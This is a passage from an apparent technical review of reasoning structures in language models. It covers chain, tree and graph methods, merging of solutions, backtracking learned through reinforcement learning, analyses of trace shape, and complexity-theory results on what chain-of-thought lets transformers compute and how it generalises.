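| Game of 24 | GPT-4o-mini | 58.0 | 11.0 | 75.0 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 68.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.3 | 73.7 | 77.3 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o-mini | 86.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 |
| ProofWriter | Llama 3.3 70B | 79.7 | 61.7 | 57.7 |
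| ProofWriter | Qwen 2.5 72B | 76.3 | 70.7 | 65.0 |
| ProofWriter | GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 51.7 | 49.0 |

The graph came first in six of the twelve comparisons, the chain in five and the tree in one. Three of the graph's wins were by two points or less. The topologies mostly did not do best on the tasks they were expected to suit. On ProofWriter, chains beat graphs by 22 points with Llama and by 11 with Qwen, while one of the graph's clearest wins was on arithmetic with Qwen.

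Exact matching penalises the graph method's wordier answers to HotpotQA. In the main results, Huang therefore uses a more lenient model-based judge for the graph but keeps exact matching for the chain and tree, which makes the graph look best on that task. When the same judge marked all three methods with GPT-4o-mini, the chain scored 95.7 per cent, the graph 91.0 and the tree 88.0.

With GPT-4o-mini, the graph also used about 16 times as many tokens as the single chain on GSM8K and 48 times as many on ProofWriter. Huang did not test chains with that many tokens, for example by voting over many samples. The tree may also have been a weak implementation, since it solved only 11 per cent of Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-4o-mini, whereas Fricke and colleagues' tree solved 63 per cent with the stronger GPT-4o.

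Even if chains are best on average, another topology might suit some problems better. *STELAR-VISION* (2025) asked two models that process both images and text to solve mathematics problems with each topology. Chains won most often, but trees and graphs together won more than half the time. This is weaker evidence for choosing a topology per problem than it sounds, because any two of three equally good methods would together win about two thirds of the time.

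### Merging whole solutions

Aggregation can also combine several attempts at the whole problem, so nobody has to work out how to split it. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) start with 16 solutions. The model reads four of them, chosen at random, and tries to write a better one. After 16 such merges, the new solutions replace the old ones and the process repeats. The method uses no outside scorer, and a wrong solution can still contribute correct steps.

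With ten rounds of merging, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 37.8 to 59.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult puzzles that require composing rules. Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, improved from 43.9 to 73.2 per cent on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Voting over a similar number of solutions gave 68.3 per cent, and repeatedly revising a single solution gave 53.3 per cent. Increasing the number of solutions the model read at once helped most when it went from one to two, which suggests that comparing alternatives matters. Voting did slightly better than merging on multiple-choice questions that depended on specialist knowledge.

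Ordinary reinforcement learning does not necessarily teach a model to merge solutions. When Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B only to solve problems directly, repeated merging worked worse than with the original model on four of five tasks. When the training included examples of merging, the trained model beat the original on four of the five, including programming, even though the training data contained no programming problems.

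A fixed schedule uses the same amount of computation on every problem. In *ODSA*, Meng and Zhang (2026) have a model decide when to request a new solution, merge existing ones or propose a final answer for checking. They compared this with simpler methods at equal cost on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The table shows average percentage accuracy over three runs.

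| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 42.7 | 45.3 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote | 44.7 | 49.3 | 65.3 |
| Model picks the best solution | 37.3 | 53.3 | 74.7 |
| One merge of all solutions | 60.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 |
| Model directs the process | 60.7 | 50.0 | 75.3 |

Merging did better than voting with all three models. Letting a model direct the process added little, since a simpler method tied with it or beat it on two models and came within a point on the third. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

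Venkatraman and colleagues found that, over successive rounds of merging, accuracy approached the share of problems for which at least one current solution was correct. On mathematics, that share stayed roughly constant. Repeated merging therefore seems to have worked mainly by spreading correct answers that the model had already found, and much less by combining partial solutions into answers that no single attempt had reached, although merging can in principle do this.

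## Branching and backtracking inside a single chain

Tree and graph methods need a harness to decide which thoughts to extend, drop or merge. A model can also search within a single reply, by writing a step, judging that it won't lead to a solution and going back to try something else. The text remains one sequence, but the dependencies between its steps form a tree or a graph. Researchers first produced this behaviour by training models on written-out searches. They later found that it could also develop when training rewarded only the final answer.

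### Training on searches that include mistakes

Published solutions usually leave out the dead ends, so language models see few examples of recovering from mistakes. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) created such examples for Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target number varies. They used twelve variants of breadth-first and depth-first search to generate 500,000 searches written out as text. Only 57 per cent of these reached the target.

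One example uses arithmetic to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The text lists five possible first steps and explores what could follow each. It then returns to the branch that began with 74 − 44 = 30 and 36 − 24 = 12, and finishes with 30 − 12 = 18. Lines such as "Moving to Node #0,4" mark each jump to another branch.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on these searches, and an identical model on correct solutions only. The search model solved 51.3 per cent of new problems and the other model 25.7 per cent, although the search model had trained on only 285,000 correct solutions and the other on 500,000. The pattern was similar for target numbers that were in neither model's training data. The comparison favoured the search model in one respect, since a single reply from it could contain dozens of attempts.

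Further training on feedback about its own searches added 5 or 6 points. The improved models also solved about 36 per cent of a sample of training problems on which the original search had failed. They solved about 4 per cent of a sample that none of the twelve programs could solve, so on those few problems, at least, the models were not just copying a program. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), works the steps of a correct solution into the model's own failed searches and trains it on the result.

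### Rewarding only the final answer

The best-documented case of a large model learning to search without example traces is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The prompt told the model to think first and then answer, but not how to think. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required format. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each response with the others to the same question:

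Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for response i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training makes that response more or less probable. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0 (leaving aside the reward for format). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so Aᵢ is about +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. Because a repaired mistake doesn't lower the reward, training can favour checking and backtracking without rewarding either directly.

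The DeepSeek model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its responses grew longer and included more checks and alternative approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. In one published response, the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait" and starts again. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer responses, since accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length.

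R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on thousands of example traces before reinforcement learning, so R1 learned its style partly by imitation.

The same training does not bring out backtracking in every model. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown with identical reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama about 30. Qwen had already checked its work and backtracked more often beforehand. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on traces that included backtracking before reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen, even if all the traces ended in wrong answers. Traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens did not help. The reward therefore seems to have strengthened habits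 that a model already had, and Llama had checked and backtracked too little for this to work well.

### Turning a trace into a tree or graph

To study these searches, researchers have to recover the branches from the text. An invented example is a trace in which a model looks for a two-digit number whose digits add up to 9 and which grows by 27 when its digits are swapped.

1. Call the digits a and b, so a + b = 9.
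2. Try 27. It becomes 72, which is 45 more.
3. Alternatively, try 18. It becomes 81, which is 63 more.
4. Wait, swapping the digits adds 9 × (b − a), so b − a must be 3.
5. With a + b = 9, this gives a = 3 and b = 6, so the number is 36.
6. Let me verify: 63 − 36 = 27.

A program can find most of the boundaries between thoughts by looking for words that signal a change of direction, here "Alternatively", "Wait" and "Let me verify". The next step is to find what each thought builds on. Thoughts 2, 3 and 4 all build on thought 1, so the trace branches there and returns to it twice. Thoughts 2 and 3 are dead ends, so a third of the steps belong to abandoned branches. Thought 5 uses both 1 and 4, and a tree would have to leave out one of these edges, while a graph can record both.

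*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds trees with a method called LCoT2Tree. A language model summarises the trace as a numbered outline and matches each thought to a step in it. If a thought matches a later step than the thought before it, it becomes that thought's child. Otherwise, it starts a new branch from the most recent thought in the outline step before its own. If the outline's second step were "find the difference between the digits", thoughts 2, 3 and 4 would all match it, and each would get its own branch from thought 1.

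*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs instead. For every pair of thoughts, a language model judges whether and how the later one depends on the earlier one. *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's internal representation of each line to group similar lines into 200 clusters, such as multiplications or lines containing "wait", and draws an edge whenever the trace moves from one cluster to another. A loop in this graph means that the trace has returned to a kind of step, but not necessarily to the same idea.

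### What the shape of a trace predicts

Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect traces from each of five reasoning models on each of four datasets. They trained a small neural network to predict from the tree whether the answer was right. Its average accuracy was between 71 and 77 per cent, depending on the model, compared with 67 to 72 per cent for predictions from length alone and 50 per cent for guessing. The tree added 7 to 15 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects, but less than 2 on programming. Wrong answers often came from traces with too many or too few branches.

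On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, predictions from Banfi and colleagues' graphs were 65 to 71 per cent accurate, about 2 points better than those from trees. The predictions relied most on early planning steps for correct traces, while for incorrect traces they relied more on middle steps that drew on many earlier thoughts. This fits the idea that merging results is a difficult part of composition, but Banfi and colleagues present it as an association, not a cause. The graphs identified only 7 to 8 per cent of the steps that contained a factual or calculation error.

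Difficulty could explain much of this, because a hard question may produce both a tangled trace and a wrong answer. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for difficulty by comparing 16 traces for each question. They tested ten reasoning models on mathematics and science. For every model and both subjects, traces with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more likely to be correct. Shorter traces and traces with less checking also tended to do better, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate on mathematics when it checked more.

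Minegishi and colleagues compared different models and found that the reasoning models produced about five loops per trace, far more than the base models, and that the most accurate model had the most loops. This does not necessarily contradict Feng and colleagues, who compared traces from the same model. A model that can backtrack may solve more problems overall and still do best on the attempts where it needs to backtrack least. Longer traces also have more chances to form loops.

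In other settings, changing course can be associated with higher accuracy. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through internal states without writing the steps down. In 32 per cent of cases, the model settled on one answer and then switched to another. Accuracy was 34 per cent higher in those cases.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, measured how directly a trace reaches its solution. They used logic puzzles, where a program can check each claim in the trace. Claims that rest on no earlier claim start with equal weight, and each claim passes its weight on equally to those that build on it. The efficiency of the trace is

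η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C*|)

where |V| is the number of claims in the trace and |C*| the number needed to state the solution. H is the entropy of the weights, which is higher when the weight is more evenly spread. If every claim carries equal weight, η is 0. If the weight rests equally on only as many claims as the solution needs, η is 1. Qwen3 235B solved one puzzle twice, once with a focused trace and once with a diffuse one, a difference that a score for accuracy would miss. Traces with higher η contained a larger share of correct claims, but η had no significant relation to length. Extra tokens went mainly into verification.

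### Selecting and editing traces

Measuring the structure of reasoning traces can help choose among several attempts. Feng and colleagues sampled 64 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and picked the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps. This raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points compared with picking at random. With five traces per question on MMLU-Pro, using Banfi and colleagues' graphs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43.2 to 54.5 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent for the best method without graphs.

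Question difficulty cannot explain these gains, because all the candidates answer the same question. But selection does not change the traces, so it shows that abandoned steps help predict errors, not that they cause them. Feng and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they call it causal evidence.

Their editing experiment comes closer to testing the cause. They took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B and cut each off after a failed branch. The model then continued each trace eight times. In other versions, they deleted the failed branch or replaced it with a short summary. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

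| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to bias the model after it has backtracked. This is plausible, since every later token depends on all the text before it. For R1, summarising the failed attempt worked almost as well as deleting it, which suggests that the details of the attempt did more harm than the information that it had failed.

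But every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer, so deleting any part of it might help, whether or not that part was a failed branch. Deleting passages of similar length that were not failed branches would test this. The result also gives no reason to discourage exploration in general, because the researchers knew which branches had failed, and that information is not available while a model is still working on a problem.

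### Whether outside search still helps

An outside tree avoids this problem because it gives the model only the path that led to the state being extended, so text from abandoned branches cannot influence the model. Cai and colleagues argue more broadly that a long trace does not ensure that a model will check its claims or give up a bad approach, so the surrounding system should have explicit ways to validate steps and roll them back.

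The case for searching in text is that training can improve the search itself. Gandhi and colleagues (2024) expected search run by an outside program to be more efficient in the short term, but thought search inside the model might work better in the long run because it is more flexible. An outside program usually follows a fixed strategy, and a failure in one branch cannot inform the others. *TSLM* (2026) adds that using an outside program makes search harder to integrate with the model's training.

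Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared the two uses of computation directly, but with independent samples instead of an outside tree. They trained small models from scratch on either written-out searches or correct solutions only. The solution-only models made many separate attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. With equal computation, separate attempts solved more problems on Countdown, while written-out search solved more on Sudoku. The advantage that Gandhi and colleagues had found for written-out search on Countdown therefore disappeared once the solution-only model could use as much computation.

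On Countdown, the search model had learned an inefficient way of searching from the program that wrote its training data. It also wrote out more than it needed to, and training it on searches that skipped one step made it perform about as well as separate attempts. Reinforcement learning improved the search models at every level of computation, while it made the solution-only models better on a single attempt but less effective over many. These models had only 17 and 38 million parameters, and a program can check both games perfectly, so the results may not apply to large reasoning models.

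Large models that search within their own text still gain from combining several traces. Majority voting raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent, and Venkatraman and colleagues also improved Gemini 3 Flash's results by repeatedly merging traces. Neither experiment tested whether using the same computation for a single longer trace, or for a tree that chose between partial solutions, would have helped as much.

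## What written steps let a transformer compute

The results of experiments on equal computation depend on the models and tasks researchers pick. Theorists have asked more generally which problems any transformer could solve in a single pass, even with the best possible weights, and how many more it could solve by writing intermediate steps first.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and someone reads out a list of swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 2 turns ABCDE into BACDE. Swapping positions 2 and 5 then gives BECDA, and swapping positions 1 and 3 gives CEBDA. The obvious method takes one step per swap, because each swap acts on the arrangement the previous swap produced.

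A transformer that has to answer at once can't use this method on a long list, because a network with 50 layers has only 50 stages of work, whether the list contains ten swaps or ten thousand. A network could work faster by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, since two given swaps always produce the same rearrangement, wherever the cups started. This handles 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. But each doubling of the list adds a round, so a long enough list still needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can carry out.

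Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources they need. Three classes matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. The circuits can use AND, OR and NOT gates, and majority gates, which detect whether most of their inputs are 1. Each gate can have any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow with the input, but only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of its length.
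- NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has at most two inputs. The pairing method for the cups fits this description.
- P contains everything that an ordinary step-by-step program can solve in polynomial time.

Each class contains the one before it. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is strictly larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. The cups are a good test case because David Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a fixed-depth circuit could track them through lists of swaps of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this holds. Finding whether the number of swaps is odd or even is much easier, since a circuit can count them without regard to order.

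### The main theorems

These theorems keep the number of layers fixed while the input length, n, grows. Most also assume the transformer stores each number in about log n bits, which is enough to count positions but not to pack the whole input into one number. Earlier work showed that such a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such transformer can track the cups through lists of every length without writing anything down.

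Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved similar results in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* for arithmetic expressions with brackets and for systems of linear equations. They took all numbers modulo a prime, so only finitely many can occur. If the same conjecture holds, a transformer of fixed depth can't answer either kind of problem directly at every size unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in that size. With written steps, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for linear equations, and the width can stay fixed. Each step carries out one operation and copies the rest, as in (2 + 3) × 4 − 1 = 5 × 4 − 1 = 20 − 1 = 19.

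Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how the answer depends on the number of steps.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Whether most digits are 1 |
| About log n | At most what a program can do with about log n bits of memory | No known problem where these steps help |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and somewhat more | Tracking the five cups |
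| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P | Large systems of linear equations |

The limits on what transformers can do apply to standard designs, but Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs of what transformers can do assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. Their version gives equal weight to the best-matching tokens and none to the rest. The proofs also require slightly more flexible normalisation than real models use.

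*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the transformer rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Under this assumption, a single pass can compute only functions in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates, so it can't compute whether a long input has an odd number of 1s. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. But if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length n, the steps don't extend what the transformer can compute. For example, if each step writes one of two tokens, log₂ n steps allow only n different chains, and a shallow circuit can check all of them at once.

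Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal build one that works for all lengths.

### How a written token carries the state

The proofs construct a transformer by hand. For the cups, it writes the arrangement after each swap as a single token, and since there are only 120 possible arrangements, 120 tokens are enough. Each pass then goes as follows:

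1. The last written token, say BACDE, is the input to the new pass, so the network starts with the current arrangement.
2. Attention works out how many arrangements the model has already written and retrieves the next swap on the list.
3. A later part of the network looks up the result in a table with an entry for each arrangement and each of the ten possible swaps. For BACDE and "swap 2 and 5", the entry is BECDA.
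4. The model writes BECDA, which becomes the input to the next pass.

The table has 1,200 entries, however long the list is. Writing the result sends it from the top of the network back to the bottom, so every layer can process it again. Feng and colleagues describe this as increasing the network's effective depth in proportion to the length of the chain.

Merrill and Sabharwal use the same idea to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records only the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved, because copying out the whole tape at every step would take too long. To read the tape, the transformer uses attention to add up the past moves, which gives the machine's position, and then to find the last token that recorded a write there.

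Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine lists of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20 per cent, the same as guessing among five options. With steps, even shallow models did well. In a control, models learned to predict the same intermediate arrangements but could not feed them back as input. They did worse than models that wrote out the steps, so the extra information in the training data doesn't explain the whole benefit.

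### Composing two functions

Some results about single passes need no unproved conjecture. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, considered prompts that list facts such as "Turing was born in London" and "London is in the UK", then ask which country Turing was born in. They proved that a single layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

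n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

where n is the number of people (and of towns and countries), H the number of attention heads, which each gather information separately, d how many numbers each head outputs, and p how many bits each number has.

In the proof, Grace knows everyone's birthplace and Faye knows each town's country. Both can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Faye doesn't know which town matters, so she has to send her whole list, which takes n log₂ n bits. One layer can pass on only H(d + 1)p bits from her part of the prompt. If that is less than n log₂ n, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier sometimes gets the answer wrong.

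With 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the right-hand side is 12,480, so the theorem applies from about 1,220 people upwards. The minimum error rate it guarantees is small near that threshold and never exceeds a third. Peng and colleagues also point out that the same reasoning covers a plain lookup, such as "Where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. The obstacle is the limited amount of information one layer can gather at a single token, and composition is one task affected by it. Writing "Turing was born in London" removes this obstacle because the town to look up is then part of the next pass's input.

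Real models have many layers. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to a nested chain of L functions. A transformer with L layers fails if Hdp is at most n^(2^(−4L)), while L + 1 layers, or one layer with L written steps, can succeed with a very small network. The theorem is important because it relies on no unproven conjecture, but it has little bearing on prompts of realistic length. Even for one layer the exponent is 1/16, so the theorem covers a network with Hdp = 1,000 only for prompts of 10⁴⁸ tokens or more. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) also notes that the bound is asymptotic.

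### How many steps a task needs

Written steps take time and money, so it matters whether a shorter chain would be enough. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* proves that extra steps keep adding power however long the chain already is. For any reasonable number of steps r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0, transformers with r(n)^(1+ε) steps can solve problems that transformers with r(n) steps can't. For example, n^1.01 steps are strictly more powerful than n. Combining earlier theorems in the simplest way could only show that n⁹ steps are more powerful than n.

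That theorem shows that such problems exist, but other results concern particular tasks. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if each attention head looks at only one token at a time, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for four tasks: deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s (parity), multiplying two numbers, finding a median, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. These bounds are close to the best possible. For example, school long multiplication of two N-digit numbers takes about N² steps, but a method based on the Fourier transform needs only about N log N.

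Steps without content help much less on parity. Amiri and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes dots instead of running parities would need a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. In their experiments on strings of up to 500 digits, small transformers still succeeded when they wrote only every third running parity, but not when the gaps were much longer.

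*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the flow of information. In its model, however the text is split in two, each new token can draw on the first part only through a short summary and a few of its tokens. Deciding whether most digits in a string are 1 then takes a number of steps proportional to the string's length, although a TC⁰ circuit can do it with a single majority gate. The number of steps a task needs therefore depends partly on how the transformer is idealised. Following a chain of pointers, where each item names the next one to look up, takes fewer steps, because the count grows with the number of lookups rather than the length of the input.

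GPT-5.2 behaved much as this theory predicts. Tomlinson and colleagues tested it on three tasks for which they had proved linear lower bounds. Its token use grew roughly in proportion to the input's length, and its accuracy fell substantially when they restricted its reasoning budget too far. Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Both models often wrote far more than the theoretical minimum, so it may be possible to shorten their traces by a constant factor.

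### What models manage without writing

Most of these theorems concern the best transformer anyone could build. *Ceiling of a Task* proves a limit that applies to any particular model, regardless of its training. It defines a task's "ceiling" as the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on it. If an experimenter replaces a model's chain with something that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens or a repeat of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed that ceiling.

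The accompanying experiments used lists of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from only 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements, so a random guess is right about 1.7 per cent of the time. Small transformers with a chain solved lists of 8 to 128 items perfectly, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain. Models trained to answer directly could track only the first part of a list, though models with more layers tracked more of it. Open-weight reasoning models, given the same problem in words, also fell to chance without their chains.

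Ordinary problems are less clear-cut because nobody knows how well a transformer could possibly do on them without written steps. On competition problems from MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. A finished chain contains results that a single pass can read in almost any order, as long as each sentence stays intact.

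Models can fail to combine facts from memory even when a question takes only two hops, as the compositionality gap in Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests shows. The depth limits in the theorems can't explain failures at so few hops, so a model's layer count is a poor estimate of how many hops it can manage. None of these experiments shows how many hops the strongest models of late 2026 can manage.

### Writing out a graph as a chain

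Trees and graphs of thought may add no computing power beyond that of a chain. A model can write out the steps of any dependency graph in sequence, putting each step after those it depends on, and look back for earlier results. To work out (2 + 3) × (7 − 4), it writes 5, then 3, then multiplies them to get 15.

Li and colleagues prove this argument rigorously. A circuit is a dependency graph whose branches split and merge, and their transformer writes the value of one gate per token, using attention to fetch that gate's inputs from anywhere earlier in the text. Feng and colleagues prove a similar result for dynamic programming, where many subproblems share the same partial answers. The argument also covers search. If a search program and all its model calls together take polynomial time, the whole computation is in P, ignoring random sampling. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem then implies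 that some transformer could carry it out in one chain.

The argument is sound, but the "some transformer" it refers to may not be the one a user has. The chain must also fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. And if the outside program can access something the model can't, such as a database, the two are no longer equivalent.

Branching without depth doesn't help either. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that any procedure with a constant number of passes is still a shallow circuit, so a vote over 100 direct answers can't overcome a shallow circuit's limit on a long list of swaps. Computational power increases with the number of passes that build on one another.

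Trees and graphs can still change how quickly and reliably a model reaches the answer, and how much computation it uses. With parallel calls, a graph could combine 1,024 swaps in ten rounds, while a chain needs 1,024 steps in a row. Attention also takes more computation as the text grows, because each new token draws on all the earlier ones. A chain of 10,000 tokens involves about 50 million pairs of tokens, compared with about 5 million for ten separate pieces of 1,000. The saving shrinks if every piece must include the same long prompt.

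Reliability can improve if a program checks each result before later steps use it. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of getting fifty steps right is about 60 per cent. A perfect checker and one independent retry per step would raise that to about 99.5 per cent, but few real checkers are perfect, and models tend to repeat their mistakes.

Using separate calls also changes what is in the model's context at each step. This can keep failed attempts out of later steps, but it can also leave out something a step needs, such as the original list when a model merges two sorted halves.

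### What a model could represent and what it learns

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal note about their own results. Questions about how much training data a model needs require a different kind of theory, such as Liang and colleagues' bounds on generalisation.

Parity shows how large the gap can be between what a transformer can compute and what it learns to compute. It is in TC⁰, and people have constructed transformers that compute it in a single pass, yet trained transformers consistently fail on long strings. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to parity's sensitivity: flipping any one digit changes the answer. The weights that compute such a function must be very precise, and training rarely settles on them. With a chain of thought, each step depends only on the previous parity and the next digit, so it is easy to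 learn. Written steps can therefore help even on problems that, according to the theorems about expressive power, a model could solve without them.

A reward for correct answers also does not determine which procedure a model learns. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task where the model must follow a chain of links. A single-layer transformer can earn a high reward by going straight along the chain or by taking long detours, so which it learns depends on the training process.

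Training a model to write out steps can make it worse than a model trained to answer directly, even on tasks that need many steps. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, fine-tuned models to judge whether statements in logic were true, then tested them on statements with longer proofs than any in training. On varied statements with fairly short proofs, models that wrote out a proof first usually beat models that answered directly. On narrow families of statements with long proofs, the proof-writing models did worse, by as much as 50 points for a model with 7 billion parameters. Theory would suggest the opposite, since written steps should matter most for long proofs. The proof-writing models did worse partly because they often kept writing and never reached an answer. They had learned by imitating supplied proofs, so models that learn from rewards on their own attempts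 may not fail in the same way.

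## Why training on steps can carry over to new combinations

Ten operations can form 100,000 different chains of five, because each of the five places can hold any of the ten. A model that writes out the result of each step has only ten kinds of step to learn, instead of needing examples of all 100,000 chains. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when D operations form D^T tasks, each a chain of length T, training on roughly D of those tasks can in theory be enough for all the rest. In the paper's experiments, transformers that wrote out their steps generalised in this way on parity problems, and to some extent on arithmetic and translation.

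The previous theorems concern what a transformer could compute with ideal weights. Whether practice on steps prepares a trained model for new chains depends on three further conditions:

1. Every step of the new problem resembles steps from training, even though their combination is new.
2. The text so far contains everything the next step needs.
3. The model uses the same learned procedure at every step, so practice at one point in a chain also helps at others.

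If all three conditions hold, each step is familiar to the model even though the whole problem is new. An example is translating English into German by way of French, when the model was trained on English to French and French to German but not on English to German.

### How errors add up

Liang and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. Suppose a problem takes T steps and the model writes k tokens at each, always choosing the most probable one. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, with an upper limit of B. Let Rᵢ be the average loss at step i when the model starts that step from a correct state, and R the average loss on the final answer when it works through the whole chain by itself. Then

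R ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

The proof starts from the first step that goes wrong. Everything before it is correct, so the mistake counts towards that step's Rᵢ. The model writes a wrong token only if the correct one had a probability of at most a half. The loss on that token is therefore at least log 2, or (log 2)/k when averaged over the step. Whatever happens afterwards, the loss on the final answer can't exceed B. Dividing B by (log 2)/k gives the factor in the theorem.

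No term on the right-hand side requires an example of the whole problem. The factor Bk/log 2 doesn't depend on the number of steps, though the sum of the step losses usually grows with it. Liang and colleagues use a task in which any mistake makes the final answer wrong to show that no better proof could remove this growth. If each of ten steps independently fails 1 per cent of the time, the answer is wrong 9.6 per cent of the time, almost the sum of the ten error rates.

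A model trained on limited data will also do somewhat worse than the best predictor available to it. With n independent training examples for each step, the bound becomes

R ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁* + … + R_T* + c√(T/n))

where the starred losses belong to that best predictor, and c depends on the size of the model and how certain the guarantee has to be (leaving aside logarithmic factors). The square root comes from sharing one predictor across all the steps. If the model learned each step separately, each would be off by about 1/√n, and the T errors would add up to T/√n. A shared predictor learns from all nT examples, so its average error is about 1/√(nT), and T times that is √(T/n). Going from 4 steps to 16 therefore doubles this term instead of quadrupling it. This assumes that n stays the same for each step. If the total number of examples is fixed, longer chains leave fewer for each step,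 and the term again grows in proportion to T.

Liang and colleagues also construct a task, based on keeping a running parity, where choosing the predictor with the lowest training error does lead to an extra loss of order √(T/n), provided T is no larger than n. The square-root term is therefore a real limitation of this way of learning.

The bound describes how errors grow, but it is too loose to predict a model's accuracy. The final loss can't exceed B, so the first inequality is informative only if the step losses total less than (log 2)/k. For ten steps of 20 tokens, the average loss per step would have to be below about 0.0035. The constant c is also very large for a model with billions of parameters.

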